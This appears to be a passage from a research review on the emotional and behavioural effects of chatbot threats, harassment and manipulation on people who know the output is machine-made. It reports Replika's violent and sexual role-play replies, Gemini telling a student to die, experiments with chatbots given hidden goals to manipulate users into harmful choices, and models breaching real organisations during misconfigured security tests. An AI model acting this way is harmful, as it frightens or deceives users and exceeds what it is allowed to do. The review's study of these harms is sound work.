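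The Reddit collection includes clearer cases of make-believe. In one role-play, a user typed that they were falling to the ground, and Replika responded by shooting the user in the head and sexually assaulting the corpse. The user wrote, "What???!!!!" Zhang and colleagues describe this as palpable emotional distress. They may well be right, but people also type that when something is outrageous enough to make them laugh, and the user had posted the exchange on Reddit. Other users handed Replika imaginary knives or guns to see what it would do, and shared the results as a challenge. These users had asked for something shocking, and some of them presumably enjoyed it.

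Zhang and colleagues also counted cases in which the user expressed no distress, if the researchers thought the behaviour could cause harm. They do not report how many users were upset, and they list this as a limitation because many posts contained no emotional reaction.

In the Reddit data, 29 percent of the Replika excerpts that people chose to post were classed as harmful. People rarely post ordinary chats, so this does not show that 29 percent of all Replika conversations are harmful. The figure also covers misinformation, such as a claim that the French Open is a golf tournament. The result depends on who classified the excerpts. Human readers found harmful behaviour in 23 percent of their 2,000 excerpts, so GPT-4o must have labelled a higher share of the others harmful.

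Complaints of sexual harassment never exceeded 3 percent of a month's app store reviews, but that figure doesn't measure how common harassment was either. Most users never write a review, and someone who deletes the app in disgust may not write one. The researchers also discarded the longest reviews to save money, and these probably included some of the most detailed accounts of distress. Calculating a rate would require a random sample of conversations or users, including those with no harassment. Luka, the company behind Replika, could draw one from its own records.

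The reviews show that people harassed by a chatbot can have the same kinds of reaction as people harassed by a person, such as disgust and fear. Namvarpour and colleagues also conclude that the emotional harm is no smaller when the harasser isn't human, but their evidence doesn't establish this because they didn't compare these reactions with reactions to the same messages from a person.

### A death wish from Gemini

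In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, the conversation was unremarkable until Gemini wrote, "This is for you, human. You and only you." It then called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe before asking him to die.

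Reddy's sister Sumedha was sitting beside him. He said in CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI* that he "freaked out" and that his heart was racing. Latin Times' *Student Freaks Out After Seeking Homework Help from Google AI* reports that he said the message scared him "for more than a day" and that his sister said she had wanted to throw out all her devices. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* reports Google's reply that large language models can sometimes produce "non-sensical responses" and that it was taking action to prevent similar ones.

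Like O'Brien in the exchange with Bing, Reddy was using a product for an ordinary task and knew that it was software. Reporters called the message a threat, but it wasn't one in the usual sense, because it didn't say that anyone would do anything to him. It was an insult followed by a request, so one might expect hurt or anger. He reported fear, and his racing heart fits that, though it fits anger or shock just as well.

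Reddy did not explain what he was afraid of. He told CBS that the message "seemed very direct", and it does address its reader as "you" in nearly every sentence. But it contained no personal details and could have been sent to anyone, so his account suggests that a message can feel aimed at someone without being specific to them. He might also have wondered for a while whether a person had written it, since it was so unlike the rest of the conversation. "Non-sensical" is an odd description of a coherent message, and an explanation of where it came from might have reassured him more.

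### People paid to provoke harmful output

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. AI companies employ people to try to coax threats, racism or sexual violence out of their chatbots and record how they did it. These testers know that they are talking to software and that the exchange is a test, because they set it up themselves, so any distress they feel can't come from mistaking the chatbot for a person.

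*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that testers have described lasting guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. It draws on an earlier study that interviewed testers and on press accounts, including a 2024 Boston Globe article by Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done the work themselves and could not forget an image of a dead face hanging by its hair. These accounts show that some testers suffer, but not how many.

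Pendse and colleagues make most of the rest of their argument by analogy. They cite high rates of distress among content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies, and among slaughterhouse workers and soldiers who have killed. These people all know that the harm they deal with is real, whereas a tester who prompts a chatbot to describe an assault knows that nobody suffered it. The analogy therefore assumes that the tester's knowledge doesn't prevent similar distress.

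Pendse and colleagues' best analogy is the virtual version of Milgram's experiment, because its participants also knew that nobody was being hurt. They add that people showed signs of stress even when they only read the victim's answers as text. But that group's heart rates had settled again by the end, and a tester may spend all day reading far more violent text.

There is better evidence on content moderators, but it does not directly show how red-teaming affects testers. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compared content moderators with people doing technical support or data labelling, and found that ongoing stress, negative beliefs and avoidant coping predicted post-traumatic stress and depression three months later. It mentions red-teaming only as work the findings might apply to. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there was little empirical research on how the work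 affects testers.

At least one study has since measured these effects. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants tried to get AI systems to produce stereotypes about their own group, students at South Korea's regional universities. Afterwards they were more distressed and more conscious of stigma, and they thought less well of their group. Five participants, a quarter of the total, reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Those who were better at the task tended to fare worse psychologically.

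The study had about 20 participants, so the share who needed support could easily be half or twice as high in a larger group. But it did measure harm in people who knew that a machine was producing the insults at their request. The insults may still have been real to them. The chatbot had no opinion of regional universities, but plenty of employers and neighbours do, and it had learned the stereotypes from human writing. Someone who succeeds in drawing out a prejudice has new evidence that it is widespread. This could explain why success hurt, and reminding people that the chatbot has no mind would not ease that hurt.

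Other testers describe guilt, which is harder to explain if guilt requires having wronged somebody. Pendse and colleagues attribute it to moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest values. To test a chatbot for racism, a tester may have to spend hours writing convincingly as a white supremacist. Testers can feel guilty about having written those sentences even though they know the chatbot isn't hurt. Some may also feel responsible for faults they miss, which could harm real users later.

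Not all testers suffer. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the AI company Anthropic paid online workers to attack its models and surveyed them about their well-being. Pendse and colleagues report that the workers felt positively about the work. The company had consulted professionals beforehand about how to protect them. Differences in material, hours and support might explain why these workers fared better than the testers who spoke to the press. Testers are also more likely to speak to the press if they have a complaint.

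Working conditions can also make testers unhappy, regardless of how real the output seems. Testers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) complained that their employers did not recognise the psychological toll of the work. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers whose system they were supposed to criticise. At another workplace, managers reassigned men who disliked testing pornographic output and gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

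Testers also differ from people like Reddy in that they play the attacker and choose what to ask for and when to stop, at least within the limits of the job. The distress in these reports is mostly guilt, disgust or hurt caused by stereotypes. None of the reports measured whether testers were afraid of a threat that a chatbot directed at them.

### The missing experiment

No known experiment varies both a chatbot's threat and whether people believe the threat is simulated, though a small or recent one could easily exist. The goodbye experiment varied Jessie's replies, but all the participants knew that Jessie was an AI. Ludlage varied both the hostility and the label, but used rudeness instead of threats.

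*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) offers a way to vary whether people believe they are talking to a chatbot or a human. Some participants talked to a chatbot that presented itself as an AI, and others to one that posed as a human. To make the second chatbot convincing, the researchers delayed each reply in proportion to its length, displayed "Jessie is writing..." during the wait, and made the chatbot ignore messages that arrived too quickly for a person to answer. They then asked participants whether they thought they had been talking to a chatbot or a human. An experimenter could add the restraint reply to this design and ask participants about fear.

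The result would be useful, but it would show only the effect of believing that someone means the threat, since a human stranger in a chat window can't physically hurt the participant either. A simulated threat also can't be carried out. To test the effect of knowing that, the experimenter would need a harm that the software could plausibly do, such as passing on something embarrassing the participant had typed. The experimenter would then tell only some participants that the program could not send anything to anyone.

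An ethics committee might accept an experiment in which a chatbot threatens to deduct just 20 cents from each participant's payment. Half the participants would know that the chatbot had no access to the payments. The experimenter could then see how much of the reaction remained when people were certain they would lose nothing. Very few people are afraid of losing 20 cents, though, so the experiment would probably measure irritation, and fear of blackmail might not respond to the same reassurance.

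## How consent, control and doubt change the effect

Vidhay Reddy's heart raced when Gemini asked him to die, but people's hearts also race in haunted houses they choose to visit. Whether a strong emotion does harm depends on whether the person wanted it and whether it later disturbs their sleep, work or decisions. Skin conductance and intensity ratings can't distinguish Reddy's reaction from that of someone enjoying a haunted house, so the experiments on labels and machine opponents mostly don't show whether the emotions they detected were harmful.

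### Fear that people enjoy

Psychologists use the term "recreational fear" for a mixture of fear and enjoyment that people seek out. Andersen and colleagues (2020), in *Playing With Fear*, measured both feelings at a commercial haunted house in Vejle, Denmark, where actors play zombies and other monsters in nearly 50 rooms. The 110 visitors in the study, aged 12 to 57, wore heart rate monitors, and cameras filmed them at the most frightening points. Afterwards they rated their fear and enjoyment, both overall and for three moments when something jumped out at them. According to Warren (2020), in *Not too scary, not too tame*, in one of these moments a man in a pig's head chased them with a chainsaw.

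Visitors' enjoyment of these moments increased with fear up to about 6 on a scale from 0 to 9, then tended to fall. Enjoyment was also higher among people whose heart rate fluctuated moderately from one few-second stretch to the next than among those whose heart rate fluctuated very little or a great deal. Slower, larger swings in heart rate went along with more fear.

In the haunted house, people who rated their fear at 6 out of 9 had the most fun. The same rating would look alarming in a study of chatbot threats, so an experimenter who asks only about fear could count the people who enjoyed the experience most as harmed.

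Everyone in the study had chosen to be frightened, so it can't show how the same scares would affect people who hadn't. Nobody assigned visitors to different levels of fear either, so the curve may partly reflect differences between visitors or between scares. The study also leaves unclear why enjoyment falls when fear is highest. Warren suggests that people may be overwhelmed, that the bodily signs of intense fear may spoil the experience, or that people may stop recognising that they are in a safe, artificial place. Only the last explanation involves perceived reality. If either of the others is right, people could find a threat too intense to enjoy even while certain that it is fake.

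Aarhus University's *Recreational Fear 101* mentions a study in which 32 percent of respondents liked horror only in certain contexts, such as the company of trusted friends. According to *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film scenes*, fear raises arousal, which people can experience as excitement, and they enjoy it if they judge that excitement to be desirable. On this account, someone can welcome a pounding heart when out with friends but dislike it at work.

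### The same words, asked for and unasked

Suppose Charles, the man from the philosophers' example, asks a chatbot to play a stalker in a horror story, and it writes, "I'm outside your house, and I know you're alone." Another user gets the same sentence from a search assistant while looking up train times. Both know a program wrote it, and both can close the window.

Charles knows why the sentence is there because he asked for it. He expected something like it and probably wanted to be a little scared. The woman looking up trains has to work out where it came from. It might be a software fault, but a hacker or a joker at the company could also have written it, and some Replika users did suspect that employees were typing the messages. Because she didn't ask for the threat, the fear is unwelcome and she lacks what would be her best evidence that the threat is simulated.

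Charles and the woman can both leave, but Charles also has more control. He can tell the chatbot to move the stalker to another town or to let the police arrive, and the story changes. The woman can only stop reading, and by then she has read the sentence. Joanne Cantor, who studied children's fright at films and television, drew much the same contrast in Education Week (1996). She said a parent reading a fairy tale aloud can change the ending if the child gets upset, whereas a television programme "just comes at you" whether or not the child is ready. Her example was *Little House on the Prairie*, a family drama that no one switches on to be scared. People don't use a search assistant to be scared either.

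Mathias Clasen, one of the haunted house researchers, also thinks control is part of the enjoyment. In an interview reprinted in *Recreational fear* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2020), he placed the "sweet spot" where people feel some control over the situation but can't fully predict it. The haunted house study did not vary control, so it supports this idea only indirectly.

Somewhat closer evidence comes from a virtual-reality game. In Lin's *Fear in virtual reality (VR)* (2017), 145 university students in Taiwan spent four minutes in a dark town with zombies approaching from all sides. They had a gun with limited ammunition and a torch with a limited battery. Afterwards they rated how much parts of the game had frightened them, from 1 to 7. Not knowing where the zombies would come from averaged 5.37 and being unable to control the weapons 5.14, while an actual attack averaged 4.59. Lin also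 asked an open question about what had been worst, and the most common answer was being unable to use the weapons effectively, given by 48 of the 145 students.

These are opinions about one game, and the experiment did not compare players who had better and worse guns. The players also kept a more important kind of control, since they could always take off the goggles. Lin's team noticed that players who ran out of ammunition while surrounded by zombies closed their eyes or turned away, and that some let themselves die in the game to get out of it. Helplessness in a story can be part of the thrill as long as the person can leave the story. For a chatbot user, the comparable worry would be that the stalker reappears in a later conversation about something else.

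Consent also has limits, and a chatbot can cross them in the middle of a game. Charles agreed to a fictional stalker, but not to one who knows his real street because he mentioned it last month, and he may not have known that the app had kept it. The Replika user with the "brother" setting had agreed to a conversation but not to flirting. Even full consent doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since some of the red-teaming testers had nightmares after asking for the violent or racist text themselves. They were doing a job, though, and could not stop whenever they had had enough.

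No study cited so far has compared requested and unrequested threats from a chatbot. Observing existing users would not show whether the request itself matters, because people who start horror role-plays presumably like horror more than people who look up trains. A fairer test would recruit only people willing to read a horror scene, then show it to half of them when they expected it and to the other half without warning during a different task. If the second group enjoyed it less, a dislike of horror could not be the reason.

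### How long fright lasts

Most people frightened by something they knew was fictional seem to be over it by the next day. Of the 144 players who answered Lin's short questionnaire the day after the game, three had had nightmares and one had dreamed about the game. The table shows how many agreed with each statement, meaning that they chose 5, 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale.

| The next day | People who agreed | Share of 144 |
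|---|---|---|
| Too scared to sleep at night | 1 | 1% |
| Afraid to walk alone at night | 5 | 3% |
| Constantly heard zombie voices | 7 | 5% |
| Afraid of the dark | 10 | 7% |
| Afraid of an attack from behind | 10 | 7% |
| Never want to play such a game again | 24 | 17% |

In the last row, about one player in six wanted no more of the genre after four minutes of play, even if they slept well. All of the players had agreed to take part. Lin had screened out anyone completely unwilling to play a horror game and had shown the rest a trailer as a warning, so the most easily frightened students were probably missing. She didn't follow the players beyond the next day. Most had never used virtual reality, which may have made the game more frightening than it would be for a regular player.

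Studies that ask people to recall their childhood report much worse effects. University of Michigan's *Scary movies, TV have lasting effects on youth* summarises a 1999 study by Kristen Harrison and Joanne Cantor of more than 150 college students. Ninety percent remembered a film or television programme that had frightened them as a child or teenager, and about 26 percent said they still felt some anxiety from it. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films, describes an analysis of 530 papers in which students wrote about such experiences. About 46 percent reported disturbed sleep and 75 percent reported anxiety. In Purdue University's *Just a movie?* (2018), the media researcher Glenn Sparks mentions a study reporting that about half a dozen people had to seek clinical help.

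These findings are compatible with Lin's. Lin measured the effects of one short session, while Harrison and Cantor asked whether anything people watched during their whole childhood had a lasting effect, so a single lasting fright counted as a yes. If every scary programme had only a 1 percent chance of causing a fright that someone would remember at 20, a child who watched 230 of them would still have a 90 percent chance of remembering at least one such fright. Students who write a paper about a frightening film will also choose one that frightened them, so the 46 percent can't be the share of all viewings that end in a bad night.

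Students may also misremember, for example by blaming a film for a fear of water they already had or forgetting how quickly they recovered. Many were children when they saw the films, and a six-year-old may not have been sure that the shark was fake, so their experiences don't show how long fright lasts in someone who knew. University of Michigan's *Long-term fright reactions extend beyond scary movies, TV shows* (2016) describes a follow-up study that also included news and documentaries, where the danger is real and viewers can't reassure themselves that it is fake.

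The evidence on chatbots is limited to individual reports. Roose slept badly after his conversation with Bing, and Reddy was scared for more than a day after Gemini's message, longer than the fear lasted for nearly all of Lin's players. Neither had asked to be frightened, which may be why the effects lasted. But the public heard about them because their reactions were unusual, and nobody has surveyed a few hundred people the day after they received a threat from a chatbot.

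### A small chance of a dreadful outcome

The woman with the train times may be almost sure that nobody is outside. Research on risky decisions gives some reason to doubt that someone who is 99 percent sure will feel about one percent of the fear.

In one study in Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, people imagined an experiment that might give them an electric shock and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, quote the description of the shock as "short, painful, but not dangerous". Others imagined they might lose $20 instead. The chance of the bad outcome was 1 percent for some people and 99 percent for others. The table shows the median amounts they would pay.

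| Imagined outcome | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance | First price as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 6% |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 70% |

People who faced a loss of money took the odds into account, though imperfectly. People who faced a shock would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of it, and only $3 more to avoid a 99 percent chance. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people distinguish between impossible, possible and certain, but give little weight to how likely a possible outcome is.

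If fear behaves like these prices, a user who is 99 percent sure that a chatbot can't send her private messages to her employer would still feel most of the unease she would feel if she were only 50 percent sure. Her unease would come from picturing her boss reading the messages, which is just as vivid at a 1 percent chance as at 50, rather than from misjudging the odds. This is close to the thought theory of fiction, except that she believes there is a small danger.

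There are three reasons to be cautious about the $7 figure. Nobody received a shock. Each person saw only one probability, so nobody could notice that they would pay nearly as much to avoid a risk 99 times smaller. And people can easily work out that 1 percent of $20 is 20 cents, whereas a shock has no obvious price.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, dealt with the last two problems. They asked 82 students how much they would pay to avoid side effects of a medicine, such as fever or memory loss. The students then made 44 choices between two medicines that carried different risks of side effects, and 44 choices between gambles in which they could lose the sums they had named. Although the two sets were worth the same to them in money, the students made matching choices in only 55 percent of cases. With the medicines, many more of them seemed to ignore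 the probabilities and avoid the worse side effect. Printing the student's own price next to each side effect made no difference, so the lack of a price probably doesn't explain the result. The outcomes in this study were also imaginary.

In a smaller study of their own, Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the description was plain, the students offered an average of $241 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 to remove a risk of 1 in a million. When it described the cancer as gruesome and painful, the averages were $250 and $211. The groups whose size they give had fewer than 20 people, so chance could have produced much of this pattern. An earlier run at the University of Chicago had results in the same direction, but Sunstein and Zeckhauser say its sample was too small for firm conclusions.

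Studies with real outcomes have given mixed results. In *Money does not stink* (von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne, 2020), 60 students smelled things like old socks and cheese and said what they would pay not to smell each one again for a minute. They then chose between gambles with smells and gambles with equivalent sums of money, knowing that one of their decisions would count. Among the 48 whose choices were usable, probability mattered less when the stakes were smells. However, the paper also describes two earlier studies with real electric shocks, in which people treated probability much as others do when gambling for money. Those studies had no money group for comparison, but their participants faced the shocks that Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants had only imagined.

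According to FORRT's online record of replications, a large 2018 project clearly failed to replicate one study from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. The original study tested whether people prefer an emotionally attractive prize when their chance of winning is low, and the replication found a tiny effect in the opposite direction. This makes the theory behind both that study and the article's separate study of shocks less secure, but it doesn't refute the result for shocks.

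The later work therefore supports the general idea but not the exact numbers, and most of that support comes from studies of imagined outcomes. Even the studies with real shocks are compatible with some unease, because people also tend to give small probabilities too much weight when gambling for money. None of these experiments measured fear, and a person can calmly pay $7 to avoid a risk, as people do when they buy insurance. Participants in all the experiments also knew the probability, while a chatbot user has to guess it and may feel more certain on some days than on others.

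Thinking about an unlikely danger can make it more frightening. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite research in which people became more concerned after discussing an unlikely risk, even when most of what they heard was trustworthy reassurance. They suggest the discussion helps people picture the harm. Someone who lies awake going over the reasons why the chatbot can't contact her boss may also become more afraid.

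### When the doubt is reasonable

A small probability can also deserve attention when the harm is large. If a user would pay $20,000 to keep certain messages from her employer, then by expected-value reasoning, avoiding a 1 percent chance of exposure is worth $200 to her. It would be reasonable for her to take ten minutes to check what the software can access. Her worry would be excessive only if it stayed the same after she learned that the app can't send anything.

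Checking may not bring that relief with AI agents, which can send messages and operate other software. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The case didn't involve threatening messages, and it doesn't show how often an agent would carry out a threat. But because a test can have real effects, a user can't conclude that an exchange is harmless just because they know it is a test.

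Doubt about whether a program can carry out a threat matters for experiments as well as for users. A participant in 2004 who believed that a computer player was harmless had little reason to doubt it. A participant today who reads "I will email your supervisor" from an assistant connected to her mailbox may report fear because she understands that it could send the email. If the experimenter counts her as someone who knew the threat was simulated, the results will exaggerate how much emotion people feel when they don't believe a threat. To avoid this, the experimenter could ask participants how likely they thought it was that the program could act, and analyse separately those who answered zero. Even then, some people will answer zero because it seems the sensible answer.

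Residual doubt of this kind is different from difficulty telling what is real. The woman with the mailbox thinks that a particular program might act on its threat, and she can check its permissions. Another user might come to believe, after weeks of conversation or during a psychotic episode, that the chatbot is a conscious enemy watching him through the walls. He believes the threat is real, and he may treat a list of permissions as part of the deception. His fear can be very strong, but it is not a response to a simulated threat as the term is used here. He needs help from other people rather than a better estimate of the odds.

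Outside observers can't always tell delusion from ordinary doubt. A Replika reviewer who worries about being watched through the phone's camera might be deluded, or might merely not have checked the settings.

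## Whether known simulations can change what people do

Users have some reason to comply with a chatbot's demand if they think it might be able to carry out its threat. Those who are certain that it can't don't have that reason, but they may still be upset, and upset people sometimes act on their feelings. Someone can also be frightened and refuse, or feel nothing and comply just to be left alone. Researchers therefore need to measure feeling, belief and compliance separately.

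Almost no research has measured whether people comply with a chatbot's threats. The closest evidence comes from studies of fake videos and of chatbots that argued for a policy or gave advice. These studies mostly measured opinions and hypothetical choices, and few of the experimenters asked about fear, hurt or guilt.

### When giving in makes sense

Suppose a message threatens a woman with a loss of $1,000 unless she pays $50. If she weighs only costs, she should pay when

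**probability of harm × size of harm > cost of giving in**

Suppose an AI threatens someone with a $1,000 loss unless she pays $50. Paying is cheaper on average if she thinks the chance of harm is above 5 percent (50 ÷ 1,000). At 10 percent, her expected loss from refusing is $100, so she should pay. At 1 percent, it is $10, so she should refuse. If she knows the threat is simulated, the probability is zero, and the size of the threatened loss makes no difference.

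This assumes that paying removes the danger. If the chance of harm is 8 percent when she refuses and still 5 percent when she pays, her $50 reduces the risk by only 3 percentage points, which is worth $30. Victims of human blackmailers face this problem too, since the blackmailer may demand more later. The problem is worse with a chatbot that has no plan behind its threat, because a program can't honour a bargain it keeps no record of.

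The calculation also shows why small acts are weak evidence of compliance. If the message demands only an apology, and she values the effort of typing one at 10 cents, the break-even probability is 0.01 percent. She might apologise while almost certain that the threat is empty, or just because she is polite. The people who stayed another minute when the companion chatbot Jessie tried to stop them leaving also gave up very little.

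The model can represent a feeling as the amount a person would pay to get rid of it. Someone who would pay $5 to stop feeling guilty might give in to an empty threat that demands $2, but not one that demands $50. Even then, giving in has to be the easiest way to end the feeling, and closing the window is usually easier. But someone attached to a companion chatbot would lose the companion by leaving. Anger can make a person less willing to give in, since an angry person may enjoy refusing. Curiosity or habit can keep someone in the conversation without making her any more willing to pay.

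### Persuasion under an AI label

Most experiments on how people respond to knowing they are dealing with an AI are about political opinions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that it was a human policy expert, and told a third group nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

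Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, and 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label. Chance could easily have produced either difference. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced the increase by up to 1.7 points or added up to 2.0, so it didn't halve the effect. Older participants were a partial exception, as the message persuaded them less when they thought an AI rather than a human had written it.

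About 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain this result, although it could explain the result for fiction labels on pictures. The comparison with the unlabelled group is less clear, because 31 percent of that group guessed that the author was an AI.

Some earlier studies did find that people rate AI sources lower. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. In another, by Böhm and colleagues, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice. Asking people how persuasive they find a message doesn't measure whether it changes their minds, and people can think poorly of a source but still accept its point.

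A conversation is also more like a threatening chatbot than a single message is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. A second group saw a card and a permanent banner saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same banner and card, but the card also quoted the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

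| What participants saw | Average shift towards the bot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label plus the bot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label had practically no effect, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99 percent said so afterwards. Almost 30 percent of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label. By contrast, learning the bot's purpose roughly halved its influence.

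Participants who had read the instructions argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They were not reliably angrier, and anger averaged below 2 on a seven-point scale in all three groups. People knew they were talking to a machine and still changed their opinions by a large amount, with little sign that they were upset.

A label may have so little effect because most of the messages relied on facts and evidence. Whether a policy would save money doesn't depend on who makes the argument, so learning that a machine wrote it gives readers little reason to reject it. The 6.3-point effect that remained after full disclosure may also be reasonable, since people can learn something from an advocate whose aim they know. A threat such as "I will ruin you" is different because it gives the reader a reason to act only if the speaker might carry it out.

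### Persuading people to act

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contest between AI and human persuaders, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human or an AI, or ask which they thought it was, so the study can't show what people do when they know they are facing a machine.

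The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were each paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI.

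The number of claims seems to have mattered more than their quality. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. Evidently, a machine doesn't have to frighten people to exploit their limited ability to check what they read.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a similar fact-based approach, and their chatbot produced shifts of about the same size in people who knew it was an AI. The two experiments differ in their policies and comparison groups, but together they suggest that AI persuasion doesn't depend on people mistaking the AI for a human.

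Hackenburg and colleagues also let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on donations. The effect on opinions in the other experiments also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But fading over months does little to protect people from a demand for immediate payment.

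Changes in belief are not a reliable guide to such behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Across their experiments, which had 14,779 participants, they found no evidence that effects on opinions and effects on behaviour were correlated. A chatbot that is better at changing minds may therefore be no better at getting people to act, and vice versa.

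### Fake videos that still influence viewers

Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, tested whether a warning cancels the influence of a deepfake, an AI-generated video that appears to show someone doing or saying something they didn't. According to a company's summary of their paper, *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, they ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched someone apparently confess to a crime or a moral transgression. Even when warned that the video was fake, a substantial share of participants relied on it to judge whether the person was guilty.

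Clark and Lewandowsky write in *Seeing is Believing* that the first two experiments used a one-minute clip in which John Carter, a fictional local politician, sits in a noisy bar with a glass of wine, talking quietly to someone off camera. Viewers knew nothing about Carter except what the experimenters showed them. When asked whether he was guilty, they might have relied on the video because they had no other information, or taken the question as a hint that there was some truth in it. Anyone who doubted the warning might simply have believed the clip.

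Petrova (2026), *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, is a news report on another study, in which deepfakes lowered support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not fully restore that support. But these viewers only suspected a fake, and someone who thinks a video is probably fake can reasonably think a little less of the politician, because it might be real.

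Other work suggests that people can recover once they are told the truth. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), 443 people received false stories about political scandals as home-made deepfakes, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes gave some of them false memories and in some cases lowered their reported intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent, but were not consistently more effective than text. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers debriefed participants and found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories. A debriefing usually explains much more than a warning label does, which may be why it worked better.

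None of these videos threatened the viewer or demanded anything, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people obey threats they know are empty, but they are relevant to how much harm a threat could do. Suppose an AI agent that can post online threatens to publish a video of Charles, the horror fan from earlier, confessing to theft. Charles knows that the confession is invented and that the website will label the video as AI-generated. If some of his neighbours would think worse of him anyway, the threat is real, and he would be wrong to dismiss it just because the confession is fake.

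### Advice from chatbots with a hidden aim

Chatbots can also steer people towards choices that are bad for them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or handling an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario came with four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

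The researchers used GPT-4o to create three assistants. A neutral one tried to help. A manipulative one had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and another had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants knew they were using an AI, but not that it might have a hidden goal. The table shows how often they switched to a harmful option.

| Type of problem | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with a list of tactics |
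|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problem | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. The abstract gives a somewhat smaller difference, with purchases at 35.8 percent for the neutral assistant and 62.3 percent for the manipulative one. Either way, the manipulative assistants had a large effect, and the list of tactics did not make people switch more often.

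Nobody lost money or followed the advice in real life, and people may give up an imaginary preference more easily than a real one. The assistants were also mostly pleasant. When the assistant with the list gave emotional advice, its most common tactic was making the user feel good, at about 46 percent of the tactics it used. Guilt made up 5 percent, and about 2 percent when the advice was about purchases. More than three quarters of the people who talked to the manipulative assistants found them helpful. The experiment shows that people trust a friendly adviser too much, which is a different weakness from giving in to a hostile one.

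*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about emotional pressure. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two versions of the chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, had the same kind of covert goal, but only one was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. A comparison group read cards with one-sided information instead. In the finance and health experiments, participants believed they were testing an AI-powered service.

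The experiments also included choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, for example, participants could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to an organisation, both of which they believed were real.

In the policy conversations, the first version used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies and the second in 8.8 percent. Both influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but the two versions' effects did not reliably differ. In the finance experiments, the version with instructions to manipulate did strengthen people's existing views more often.

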